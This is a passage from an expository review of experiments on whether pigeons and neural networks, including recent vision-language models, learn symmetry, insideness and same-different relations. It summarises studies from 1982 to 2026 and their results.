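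The five birds that finished then had twelve test trials each, one per session, with pairs drawn from six new figures. Each trial required 30 pecks, and neither key brought food. On 44 of the 60 test trials, the birds gave most of their pecks to the correct kind of figure. They favoured the wrong kind on 11 trials, split their pecks evenly on 2 and did not respond on the other 3. This result is weakened by the use of only three new symmetrical figures and three new asymmetrical ones, because a chance resemblance between one of them and a training figure would have affected several trials.

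*Symmetry recognition by pigeons* (Delius, Delius and Lee, 2017) describes a further experiment, which Delius published with Nowak in 1982. Those pigeons also sorted new patterns correctly, and an unusual number of their scores were above 90%. In another test, pigeons learned more easily when all the rewarded patterns were symmetrical and all the unrewarded ones asymmetrical than when the experimenters mixed the two kinds. Symmetry evidently helped the birds, as resemblance had helped Wasserman's pigeons learn cats and cars faster than random groups.

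Delius's own next attempt, in 1985, failed. He and another colleague showed eight pigeons twelve small patterns at once on a computer monitor. Some birds had to find the one symmetrical pattern among eleven different asymmetrical ones, and the others had the opposite task. After 20 sessions the birds were right 9% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. The experimenters concluded that the task was too complex and never published the result.

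In 1999 Huber, Aust and colleagues reported in *Limits of Symmetry Conceptualization in Pigeons* that they could not reproduce the 1982 findings. They trained one group of pigeons on patterns of 12 to 18 squares scattered over a nine-by-nine grid, and another on compact patterns of six stacked horizontal bars. According to Delius and colleagues, the first group reached about 90% correct and the second only about 60%. The first group then did well on new scattered patterns but very poorly on compact ones.

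Huber and colleagues next took symmetrical patterns from the training set and moved a few squares in each. Three of the new patterns were still symmetrical and three were not, but the pigeons mostly classed all six as symmetrical. Exemplar-based generalisation would produce this result because all six closely resembled trained symmetrical patterns, whereas a relational rule would have separated the two sets of three.

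Finally, the researchers trained three groups of new birds using copies of Delius and Nowak's patterns, the original training procedure, or both. Only one group learned properly, reaching about 70% correct, and none scored much above 50% on new patterns. Huber and colleagues concluded that pigeons' use of symmetry depends on the type of pattern and does not come easily to them.

### Screens that only pigeons find faulty

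Delius had meanwhile begun to suspect the monitors. Pigeons see faster flicker than people do. In his tests with a green light, pigeons could see flicker at up to 73 flashes a second on average, while three people could see it only up to 44. Huber's screen probably redrew its picture about 50 times a second, so it would have looked steady to the experimenters but flickered for the birds. In an unpublished test, four pigeons had learned several patterns, but their accuracy fell close to chance when the patterns began to flicker 30 times a second, and recovered only to about 70% after five more sessions.

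The monitors also distorted the patterns. The beam in a cathode-ray screen drew each line from left to right, which left a faint light edge on one side of a white shape and a faint dark edge on the other. People need a magnifying glass to see this, but pigeons inspect a key from within eight centimetres. Delius and colleagues trained four pigeons to tell a square drawn in the usual direction from the same square drawn from right to left. By the end, 75% of the birds' pecks were correct, so a pattern meant to be symmetrical may not have looked symmetrical to a pigeon.

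Delius and colleagues also objected to Huber's patterns. Each bar and each square was symmetrical on its own, so even the asymmetrical patterns consisted entirely of symmetrical parts. A bird that attended to the parts would have found symmetry in both kinds of pattern.

These objections may explain why some of Huber's birds learned little, but they explain the test with moved squares less well. The birds in that test had already learned to sort their training patterns, reaching about 90% in the better group, despite any flicker, distortion or locally symmetrical squares. However, moving a few squares leaves most of the others mirrored, so a bird that judged *how* symmetrical a pattern was, much as Wasserman's pigeons judged how varied a display was, would also have classed the altered patterns with the symmetrical ones. The test is therefore strong evidence against an all-or-nothing rule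 but weaker evidence against a graded sense of symmetry.

Delius's group then returned to slides, training three pigeons to choose between a symmetrical and an asymmetrical pattern. The birds earned millet for pecking the symmetrical one. The researchers had planned to train another group on the opposite rule, but the laboratory closed before they could. Once a bird gave at least 80% of its pecks to the symmetrical patterns in two consecutive sessions, each later session included eight unrewarded trials with one new pair. A bird passed the test if it favoured the symmetrical pattern on at least five of the eight. A bird choosing at random would pass about 36% of the time, and a bird that consistently preferred one pattern for reasons unrelated to symmetry would pass half the time.

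| New pairs | Tests passed by the three birds |
|---|---|
| First series, white on black | 19 of 24 |
| Second series, white on black | 10 of 12 |
| Third series, with the codes on the slides reversed | 9 of 12 |
| Symmetrical about a slanting or horizontal axis | 16 of 18 |
| Stacked bars, as in Huber's compact patterns | 12 of 18 |
| Coloured patterns | 9 of 18 |

Without the coloured patterns, the birds passed 66 of 84 tests, or 79%. The three birds passed 19, 24 and 23 of their 28 tests. In the second series they passed 9 of 12 tests with old pairs, or 75%, so they did about as well on new patterns as on familiar ones.

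In the 1982 experiment, the equipment identified the correct pattern by reading a code of small holes in the edge of each slide. A questioner at a seminar had asked whether the birds might have seen light from these holes. The series with reversed codes addressed this concern, and the reversal made no clear difference. The 1978 experiment had used projectors without any code.

The collapse in the birds' performance on coloured patterns is the main problem for the claim that they used a relational rule, because colour has nothing to do with symmetry. Delius and Nowak had seen the same collapse years earlier. Delius and colleagues suggest that the birds' preferences for certain colours overrode their training, and that they may have avoided symmetrical three-colour patterns because these looked like wasps. With more training, the birds recovered on single-colour patterns but still did poorly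 on three-colour ones.

Delius and colleagues claim only that pigeons are capable of "at least a partial categorization" of patterns by symmetry, and the evidence supports this. The birds' success with slanting and horizontal axes is hard to explain by resemblance alone, since the training patterns all had vertical axes. However, the researchers tested only three birds and did not repeat Huber's test with moved squares. Huber's group later built a display without the flicker and distortion but had not used it to study symmetry by 2017.

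### Teaching insideness by colouring

*Insideness* is the relation between a point and a closed curve that surrounds it. In the 1989 experiment by Herrnstein and colleagues, four pigeons saw 80 slides, each with one curve and one dot. Two birds earned grain for pecking when the dot was inside the curve, and two when it was outside. Some curves had a bay, where the outline dents inwards, or a bulge, where it pushes outwards. A dot in a bay is outside the curve and a dot in a bulge is inside it, but the line bends round both dots in much the same way. A bird that looks only at the area near the dot therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

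The researchers measured learning by the share of pecks that went to rewarded slides, so a score of 0.5 means the bird did not distinguish them from unrewarded slides. After 49 sessions with the same 80 slides, the four birds scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

This failure is odd even if pigeons cannot grasp the relation, because they could have memorised the slides. Pigeons had learned arbitrary divisions of 80 photographs in about a dozen sessions. To check the procedure, Herrnstein and colleagues put a green filter on half of the slides with the dot inside. The two birds for which green meant no food then scored almost perfectly on the green slides, and the other two improved a little. The birds could evidently learn with this equipment, though part of the success may have come from their aversion to novelty, which would have stopped them pecking at green slides anyway.

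These birds learned neither the relation nor an arbitrary list, so the 49 sessions are weak evidence for Herrnstein's puzzle. Herrnstein and colleagues suspected that curves and dots are unnatural for pigeons to look at. The slides may also have looked too much alike to memorise.

The vision scientist Shimon Ullman had suggested that people solve insideness with a *visual routine*, a series of steps for processing what they see. One such routine would be to mentally colour in the curve and then check whether the dot lies on the colour. Herrnstein and colleagues did the colouring for the pigeons by filling the insides of the curves with bright red. They also changed the slides to a white curve and dot on a black background, and used only 40 of them. The birds began to sort these slides within four sessions.

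The researchers then added the other 40 slides, with the insides in a dark red that people could barely distinguish from black. The birds did not transfer their skill to these slides at once, but soon learned them. After 14 sessions, the researchers made the insides of the first 40 slides black, the same as the outside. The birds' scores dropped, though not all the way to chance, then rose slowly to the mid-0.80s or above over about 55 sessions. To test whether the birds were only recognising arrangements of dot and curve they had memorised while the insides were red, the researchers moved the dots to new places in the other 40 slides and made those insides black too. All four birds sorted the new arrangements immediately.

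The birds had learned to look for a dot in the rewarded position and ignore a dot in the other, which is narrower than learning the full relation. They almost never pecked at slides with no dot, but usually pecked at slides with one dot inside the curve and one outside, whichever position their training had rewarded.

The hardest test used 30 slides with curves of new shapes, shown over three sessions. Scores on the training slides were above 0.9 by then.

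| Pigeon | Food when the dot was | All 30 new slides | The 10 with the dot in a bay or bulge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inside | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 2 | inside | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | outside | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 4 | outside | 0.80 | 0.46 |

These scores amount to partial transfer, and three of the birds scored at about chance on the slides that most need the relation. On the other 20 slides, a rougher rule would often have worked, such as whether the line surrounds the dot closely on most sides. The same birds could sort familiar slides with a dot in a bay or bulge, but they had seen those for more than a hundred sessions and might have remembered them. Herrnstein and colleagues counted these failures as evidence that natural systems generalise conservatively. They also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a dot is inside a sufficiently convoluted curve.

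The colouring clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show how much. When the researchers added the red, they also switched from black figures to white figures on a black background, and no bird trained on the new slides without the red. Clearer slides may account for part of the improvement.

### Networks that learn to colour

Ullman's routine also works as a computer program. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) trained networks to label each pixel in a picture of a single closed curve as inside or outside it. A picture only 32 pixels wide allows more than 10⁴⁷ such curves, so no network could memorise them all.

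Two methods always give the right answer. One is to follow a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the picture and count how often it crosses the curve. If the number is odd, the pixel is inside. The other is colouring, which in this version starts from the outside. The pixels along the border of the picture count as outside from the beginning, and the program then repeats two steps:

1. Mark every pixel next to an outside pixel as outside.
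2. Remove the mark from any pixel that is part of the curve.

When the marks stop changing, the unmarked pixels within the curve are the inside. For example, in a picture five pixels by five, the curve might be a square ring of eight pixels around the centre. The marks spread from the border onto the ring, the second step wipes them off, and the centre stays unmarked, so it is inside. If one side of the ring is missing its middle pixel, the marks enter the gap in the first round and reach the centre in the second, so the centre is outside.

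Villalobos and colleagues proved that two kinds of fairly small network can carry out these methods exactly. A convolutional network with its filters spread out to cover more of the picture can count crossings. A recurrent network, which here applies the same filters to the picture repeatedly, starting each time from its previous result, can do the colouring with a single filter three pixels wide.

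The networks did not learn either method from ordinary training. The researchers drew three families of curves in pictures 42 pixels wide and trained networks on 95,000 pictures from one family. The best designs labelled nearly every new picture from the same family perfectly, but none of them generalised to the other families. Networks trained on shapes with few corners also failed on shapes with more corners. Training on two families did not reliably improve results on the third. Units in one network responded to details such as closely spaced parallel lines or the gap at the centre of a spiral, which were typical of the training curves but irrelevant to insideness. A recurrent network learned to spread the marks but not to stop them at the curve.

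Training on smaller pictures solved most of the problem. Training a recurrent network involves tracing each error back through every repetition, which works badly when there are many, and small pictures need fewer. Villalobos and colleagues trained networks on a new, more random family of curves in pictures 14 or 18 pixels wide, then ran them for longer on the 42-pixel pictures. The networks labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80% of the pictures in every family. After training on large pictures from the same random family, the figure had been below 40% for two of the three test families. The networks trained on small pictures had learned the colouring routine without being shown it.

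The researchers also tried showing a network the correct marks after every round, instead of only the final answer. This worked too, and it is the closest parallel to the red slides of 1989, because both showed the learner an intermediate step it would otherwise have had to discover. The network learned a much more general skill than the pigeons did, but it had also seen far more curves.

### Symmetry in image networks

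In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) tested whether a network had learned symmetry. They took a convolutional network that could already recognise objects in photographs and trained it on 8,000 pictures of random shapes, half of them symmetrical. It was right on 99.9% of new pictures made in the same way. The researchers then made small changes to the training pictures that reversed the right answer. They removed a piece from one half of each symmetrical shape, and mirrored one half of each asymmetrical shape to make it symmetrical.

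The network's accuracy on these "deliberate" samples was 81.3%. It classed every symmetrical picture correctly, but it also classed 37% of the asymmetrical ones as symmetrical. Each asymmetrical picture was a damaged copy of a symmetrical one from the training set. The pigeons in Huber's laboratory made the same kind of error when the experimenters moved a few squares.

Yan and Zhou added the altered pictures to the training set, trained a new network and devised further changes, such as enlarging one half or adding a small shape to one side. Accuracy on the new changes was 90.9%, and after one more round it was 98.4%. They also tested each network on very different pictures, with triangles, squares and balls in mirrored or unmirrored positions. The error rate fell from 6.3% for the first network to 0.7% for the third. A more varied training set therefore helped, as a larger set of photographs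 had helped Katz and Wright's pigeons.

The networks generalised less well in other tests. Another network had to judge whether every shape in a picture of several shapes was symmetrical. It scored 98.4% on familiar kinds of shape and 56.6% on new kinds. Enlarging the familiar shapes barely changed its score. The researchers also tested their best symmetry network on photographs of faces, some of them stitched together from halves of two different people. It was right on 81.9% of the photographs, but a network that always answered "stitched" would have been right on 79%.

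Yan and Zhou also gave 15 people examples of symmetrical and asymmetrical shapes without telling them the rule. Thirteen passed every round of the test after seeing between 24 and 300 examples. The other two tried ideas such as roundness or resemblance to living things but never found the rule. Yan and Zhou take this as a sign that people reach an "aha moment" and networks do not. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adults already had the idea of symmetry and only needed to guess that it was the rule.

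Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry perception by deep networks*, tried to remove the short cut along the axis. Their pictures were grids of random grey squares, twenty across, and in half of them the right side mirrored the left. Some pictures had a plain grey band down the middle. When the band was wide, a network had to compare columns near the left and right edges. The researchers trained networks on pictures with no band or a band four squares wide, and tested them on bands up to 18 squares wide.

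Seven networks that had learned to recognise objects in photographs did badly when the experimenters trained only new final layers on top of them. When all the weights could change, the best three were perfect on the trained band widths and did well on similar ones, but accuracy fell by 20 to 50 points on bands of 14 squares or more. The networks also misjudged thoroughly asymmetrical pictures about as often as nearly symmetrical ones. If they had been comparing the two sides, they should have made fewer errors on the thoroughly asymmetrical pictures.

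The researchers then compared three networks designed to detect relations between distant parts of a picture. A convolutional network with spread-out filters and a recurrent network both learned from scratch on 100,000 pictures. The third, a transformer, had already trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and the researchers trained only a simple final classifier on symmetry. The recurrent network was nearly perfect at every band width, while the other two got worse on the wide bands. On photographs whose right half had been replaced with a mirror image of the left, the recurrent network scored 97%, the transformer 89% and the convolutional network 70%.

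The recurrent network seems to have learned a routine that spreads outwards from the axis. It needed fewer than 30 repetitions to exceed 99% when the columns that had to match lay near the middle, and about 50 when they were eight squares out.

The recurrent network's advantage disappeared when the training pictures were ordinary photographs, whose two sides never match exactly. The three designs scored 91%, 88% and 92% on new photographs, with the transformer slightly ahead, and none generalised back to the grids of grey squares. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that recurrent connections probably matter for symmetry, perhaps in brains as well. Their experiment supports this for exact mirror images, but the transformer was handicapped because only its last step learned the task.

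Ten volunteers did very well on the same grids after a few examples, even though the instructions did not mention symmetry. But their test pictures all had the same band width as their examples, so their scores show how quickly people find the rule, but not whether they could handle the wide bands that the networks failed on.

### Tests of current models, 2025 and 2026

The networks of 2017 and 2021 were each trained on one task, either symmetry or insideness. Vision-language models are mostly tested on these relations through questions in words, and in tests published between November 2025 and October 2026 they were unreliable on both. The models tested, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, already have successors, and later models may score higher.

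Part of the difficulty may lie in how the models use visual information. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the transformers that turn pictures into numbers. The experimenters trained a *probe*, a small extra network that reads those numbers, to separate figures from backgrounds in natural images. They then tested it on pictures divided into columns, one of which had mirror-symmetrical edges. The probe's accuracy was between 53% and 57% for the six transformers with the best results. When the experimenters trained the probe on the symmetrical pictures, accuracy rose to between 72% and 82%. The transformers' numbers therefore contained information about symmetry, but a probe trained on natural images made little use of it.

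Adding language to a vision model does not necessarily help. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Wang, 2025) uses an odd-one-out test of 43 concepts, in which all but one of the pictures share a concept. Transformers that process only images had the highest accuracy and did better than young children. Vision-language models did worse than their vision-only counterparts, and their pattern of successes was less like people's.

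*SPHINX* (2025) includes a task called symmetry fill, on which people scored 76%, GPT-5 61%, Claude Opus 4.5 41% and Gemini 3 Flash 11%. These models' scores differ by up to 50 points, while the best model is 15 points below people, so an average for vision-language models would mean little here.

Models that generate video can also attempt symmetry by drawing the answer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), the experimenters gave Google's Veo 3 a grid with a coloured pattern on its left half, had it complete the right half as a mirror image, and counted the wrongly coloured cells. They also gave it visual analogies, in which it had to change an object in the way an example showed. When the analogy called for a reflection, the model tended to reflect the object, but about a different axis from the one in the example. It scored worse when the experimenters allowed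 for more attempts, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random errors.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shows models an object built from 10 to 15 cubes and asks whether its silhouette is symmetrical. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered 60% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 51%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 58%. With 100 questions per task, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so none of the three did detectably better than a fixed answer. Having twelve other models do extra reasoning before answering did not help on this task.

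The most direct recent test of insideness is *CurveBench*, by Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026). They drew 756 pictures of closed curves that never touch, some nested inside others, and asked models to list which region lies directly inside which. An answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right.

| Model | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 28.7% |
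| GPT-5.2 | 38.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.0% |

The hard pictures include mazes, imitation contour maps and crowds of curves. Some low scores on them have causes other than a failure to judge insideness. Mohseni and colleagues scored separately whether a model had found the right number of regions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the number wrong on 22% of its attempts at the easy pictures and the full answer wrong on 29%, so about three quarters of its failures included a miscount. The share was similar on the hard pictures. Contradictory instructions may also have lowered some models' scores, because one sentence required the outer region to be listed before the inner one and a later sentence required the reverse.

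Mohseni and colleagues then trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the easy pictures of simple curves, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on new easy pictures rose from 21.7% to 31.7%. On the hard pictures, which were mazes, it rose only from 7.9% to 9.0%, or five more correct answers out of 456.

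## Same-different judgement in image networks

A network that judges symmetry can rely on matching parts always being at mirrored positions across an axis. In a same-different picture, the two items can be anywhere, so the network has to compare whichever two places they occupy.

A convolutional network has no operation that directly compares two regions of an image. Its filters respond to local patterns, so two distant items can affect the same unit only in later layers. Nothing in training favours weights that compare regions over weights that respond to particular shapes. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), a network that names objects needs only a description of each object. To judge sameness, it must describe two objects separately and decide based on how they relate.

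Convolutional networks are best at naming objects. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) compares the three kinds of category from animal research with what image networks have achieved. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best network of 2020 left the right label out of its five guesses about 1.2% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the one person whose score had been published. Stabinger and colleagues knew of no study that had tested networks on arbitrary categories the way experimenters test pigeons. They argued that relational categories were harder for networks than the other two kinds.

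### Sameness against spatial relations

The main evidence for a split came from "Not-So-CLEVR", a 2018 study by Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre at Brown University. Their companion paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018), describes two of the experiments.

The first used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, or SVRT, a set of 23 problems that François Fleuret and his colleagues published in 2011. Each problem divides pictures of black closed curves into two classes by a rule. In problem 1 the rule is that two curves are identical, and in problem 9 it is that the largest of three curves lies between the other two. Ricci and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on every problem and kept the best result for each. The networks did worse on problems involving sameness than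 on those involving only position. On problem 20, where one curve is a reflection of the other, the best network was still near chance after a million examples, whereas Fleuret's human volunteers had needed about six.

The SVRT problems differ in many ways besides the rule, including the number of curves, so for the second experiment the researchers made pictures that could be used to test both kinds of rule. Each picture contained small squares of random black and white pixels on a blank background. One network had to report whether two of the squares were identical. Another, trained on the same pictures, had to report whether the squares were arranged more horizontally or more vertically.

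The networks learned the spatial rule at once and approached 100% accuracy in every condition. For sameness, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights in each condition, with 20 million pictures each. Some never rose above chance, and more than half failed once the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide. The networks that learned did less well with larger pictures and with pictures containing more squares.

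Larger squares made no difference. There are 512 possible patterns of three pixels by three and about 563 trillion of seven by seven, so a network that memorised individual patterns should have struggled with the larger ones. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks instead learned "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another, so that identical items in the two regions cancel out. This resembles the left-minus-right solution that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, but their network received each item through its own fixed set of inputs. In a picture, a template can slide to wherever the items are, but it fits only pairs separated by one distance and direction.

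The number of templates needed grows quickly with the size of the picture. Two non-overlapping squares of four by four pixels can be arranged relative to each other in 6,360 ways in a picture 60 pixels wide, and in 62,280 ways in one 180 pixels wide. A spatial rule doesn't need these templates, because rough positions are enough to tell whether the squares are side by side or one above the other.

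These experiments measured how easily networks fitted their training pictures, which is less demanding than transfer. The researchers report that in their follow-up work the networks of the day could not transfer sameness to new objects even after hundreds of thousands of examples. When they fed the two items to a network through separate channels, however, it learned sameness easily. They concluded that the networks probably lacked attention and the ability to group a scene into objects, which in brains involve signals that travel backwards as well as forwards.

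*Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* (2021), from another laboratory, reports that convolutional networks again learned spatial relations much more easily than sameness. The experimenters also recorded volunteers' EEG, which differed between the two kinds of problem. They attribute the difference to working memory and attention. People nevertheless solve both kinds, so extra processing in the brain does not show that a network without it must fail.

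### Deeper networks, and pictures of a new kind

The networks tested in 2018 were small. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network with fifty layers, on the same SVRT problems. After training on 28,000 pictures, it scored above 90% on the same-different problems too. With only 1,000 pictures, it again did worse on same-different problems than on problems about position. Other groups also found that deeper networks did better. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* (2023) cites results above 99% on problem 1 for networks of the ResNet family and at chance for AlexNet, an older and shallower design.

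This refuted the view that no network can judge sameness in a picture with a single forward pass. But it left open what the deeper networks had learned, because the same program generated the training and test pictures.

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained networks on 28,000 pictures from SVRT problem 1 and tested them on nine new kinds of picture that follow the same rule. Some kinds, such as irregular polygons, look much like the original curves. Others have thicker or coloured lines, filled shapes or arrows. In the "lines" set, each item is a bent line made from two open squares, and the two items in a "different" picture are mirror images.

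Puebla and Bowers measured success with essentially the index that Herrnstein's group calculated from pecking rates. For the networks, this is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" picture receives a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one, so 0.5 is again chance. The index does not depend on where the network sets the boundary between the two answers, so a badly placed boundary cannot explain a low value.

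On new pictures of the original kind, every network scored above 0.9. ResNet-50 also scored above 0.8 on the irregular polygons, regular polygons and open shapes. On the coloured, filled, "lines" and "arrows" pictures it scored 0.7 or lower, which Puebla and Bowers class as poor. Networks of 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern, so greater depth, which had solved the 2018 task, did not solve this one. A *relation network*, which is designed to compare the contents of every pair of locations, did better overall but was also poor on the coloured, "lines" and "arrows" pictures.

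Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on nine of the ten kinds of picture and tested them on the tenth. Scores rose but remained weak on "lines" and "arrows". They also trained the networks with every kind of picture on another task, reporting whether the lower item was to the left or right of the upper one. The networks did this almost perfectly, even with the kinds of picture on which they failed to judge sameness. Their trouble with unfamiliar pictures was therefore not a general inability to process them.

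Even training on all ten kinds of picture did not produce a general rule. On four further kinds, the networks did acceptably on rectangles and poorly on the other three, mostly because they called different items "same". One of those three, connected squares, differed from the "lines" pictures, which the networks had learned well, only by a single horizontal stroke added to each item.

The 2018 remedy, which gave each item its own channel, was also incomplete. When Puebla and Bowers trained such networks on irregular polygons, the networks still did poorly on the "lines" and scrambled pictures. After training on all ten kinds of picture, their score on connected squares rose from poor to excellent, but transfer to new kinds was still imperfect. A network may therefore compare two objects badly even when it doesn't have to find them first.

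Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks could not learn sameness and that some sort of symbolic machinery might be necessary. In a Nautilus article, Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept but warned against claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind, who helped design the relation network, made a similar point about absence of evidence.

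### Pretraining

The ResNets of 2021 and 2022 differed in depth from those of 2018 and, unlike them, had learned to label photographs before they saw a same-different picture. Training on an earlier task is called *pretraining*, and further training on the new task is *fine-tuning*. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) set out to separate the effects of network design, pretraining and the pictures used in fine-tuning.

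They compared ResNet-50 with a standard image transformer. Each network started with random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet, or weights from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's training set contained 400 million captioned pictures. They then trained every version on four kinds of item: closed squiggles like those of SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 pictures made from 1,200 items, and the test pictures used other items.

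Without pretraining, both designs scored at chance on new squiggles, although their error on the training squiggles had fallen to zero. They had memorised the 6,400 pictures, much as pigeons trained on eight photographs learned their pairs but did not transfer to new ones. Fifty layers were not enough without pretraining, at least with this many pictures. With CLIP pretraining, the transformers scored almost 100% on new items of all four kinds, and the ResNets came close.

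The harder test was transfer from one kind of item to another. Each figure in the table is the CLIP transformer's median percentage correct over five training runs, with chance at 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
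| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The transformer fine-tuned on squiggles transferred almost fully to every other kind of image. It also did well on computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, where two copies of an object could differ in angle, lighting and distance. CLIP transformers scored between 80% and 90% on these pictures without training on them, which no other combination of design and pretraining did consistently.

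The same transformer failed on squiggles after fine-tuning on photographs or coloured shapes. Since the network and its pretraining were identical, the failure must come from the fine-tuning pictures. A network can tell two coloured shapes apart by colour or texture alone, whereas two squiggles differ only in shape. To find out what the networks compared, Tartaglini and colleagues showed them pairs that matched in only some respects. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" to 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. After fine-tuning on the same shapes in plain grey, it did so for 2%. A transformer trained on the coloured shapes without pretraining went almost entirely by colour, so the relation it had learned was "same colour".

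Network design also mattered. After fine-tuning on squiggles, the CLIP ResNet averaged 83.9% on the other three kinds, against 97.8% for the transformer. Self-attention may explain the difference, because it can relate distant patches from the first layer, which convolutional filters cannot. The two networks also differ in size, but a larger convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet still did worse than the ImageNet transformer, which suggests that size was not the reason.

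Tartaglini and colleagues then tested their best transformer on the pictures that Puebla and Bowers's networks had failed on. It was perfect or nearly perfect on all the original kinds except "lines" and "arrows". It answered "same" to every "lines" picture, including the "different" ones, in which the two items are mirror images. To test whether the mirroring caused these errors, the researchers built "different" pairs from an item and its own reflection. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. Pretraining often includes pictures flipped left to right, which teaches a network to treat an object and its reflection alike. Some of the 2022 failures may therefore have occurred because the networks classed mirror images as the same, not because they lacked the relation. The "arrows" errors are harder to explain this way, and the researchers suspect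 that the network had trouble separating arrows that overlapped or lay close together.

The transformer also called nearly every pair of rectangles or straight lines "same", although the items differed in length or width. It seems to answer "same" when two items are similar enough, using a threshold it learned from squiggles. The items in these sets resemble one another more than squiggles do. Geiger and colleagues had predicted such a margin of error. The margin helps, because a network that required every pixel to match would have failed on the three-dimensional objects.

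The best result was also somewhat unstable. One of the five runs of the squiggle-trained transformer did much worse than the others on new kinds of item, which the median does not show.

### Two stages inside a transformer

High accuracy on new kinds of picture is good evidence that a network has learned a relation, but different calculations can give the same answers. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked inside transformers to find out how they judge sameness. Each picture showed two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. Objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. Each object filled either one whole patch or a block of four, so the researchers could trace which patches belonged to which object.

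The first test used the transformer's attention. Each of its twelve layers contains twelve *attention heads*, separate copies of the self-attention operation, and each head sets the proportions in which every patch takes information from the others. For 1,000 pictures, the researchers measured how much of an object's attention went outside the object. In the CLIP transformer, heads in the early layers mostly attended within one object. Attention to the other object peaked at layer six, and after that most attention went to the background, where the network may have been storing its results. Lepori and colleagues call the first half of this process the perceptual stage and the second the relational stage. Nobody had built these stages into the network, and a transformer trained on the task from random weights did not develop them.

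Attention shows where information can flow but not how the network uses it, so the second test changed the information itself. Suppose a picture contains a red circle and a blue circle, and the network answers "different". The researchers ran the network on another picture containing red, copied the part of its internal numbers that appeared to represent red, and used it to replace the part for blue. If the answer changed to "same", they had found where the network stored colour. In the first few layers, they could replace colour and shape independently, so the network was storing them separately. This stopped working from layer five onwards, which fits with the comparison having already begun. The researchers found the relevant part by searching for one whose replacement changed the answer. Critics have warned that such a search can succeed for the wrong reasons, and Lepori and colleagues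 ran a control to guard against this.

The researchers used the same technique to insert invented colours and shapes, as lists of numbers that matched no real object, and checked whether the network still compared them correctly. It did best when the invented list was the sum of two real ones, did fairly well when it lay between two real ones, and failed when the numbers were random. The comparison therefore did not depend on memorised objects, but it worked only for lists similar to those the network normally used. Marcus had described a similar limit on generalising outside the space of training examples.

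In the third test, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, so it first had to classify each pair as "same" or "different". The researchers trained a probe to read this classification from the network's internal numbers. The probe also yielded a direction for "same" and one for "different", each a fixed list of numbers that could be added to the representation of any pair. At layer five, adding the "different" list to a pair of identical objects reliably made the network behave as if the objects differed. Adding the list that matched the pair's actual relation had little effect. At that layer, the network had a single representation of "same" for many different objects. Minegishi and colleagues find a similar order in current vision-language models, with objects represented in early layers and relations in later ones.

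Lepori and colleagues also compared five kinds of pretraining. DINOv2, DINO and MAE learn from pictures without captions or labels.

| Pretraining | Pictures in pretraining | Correct on new pictures of the same kind | Correct on realistic 3D pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% |
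| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 49.9% |

The two stages were clearest in CLIP and DINOv2, less clear after training on ImageNet labels, and absent in DINO and MAE. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining matters more than its form. But as the last column shows, DINOv2, which had the two stages and was pretrained on more than a hundred million pictures, scored at chance on the realistic pictures, where CLIP did well. CLIP may have gained from its larger and more varied set of pictures, or from captions that contain phrases such as "two of". The experiments do not separate these possibilities, because no network had only one of these advantages.

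### Changing only the training method

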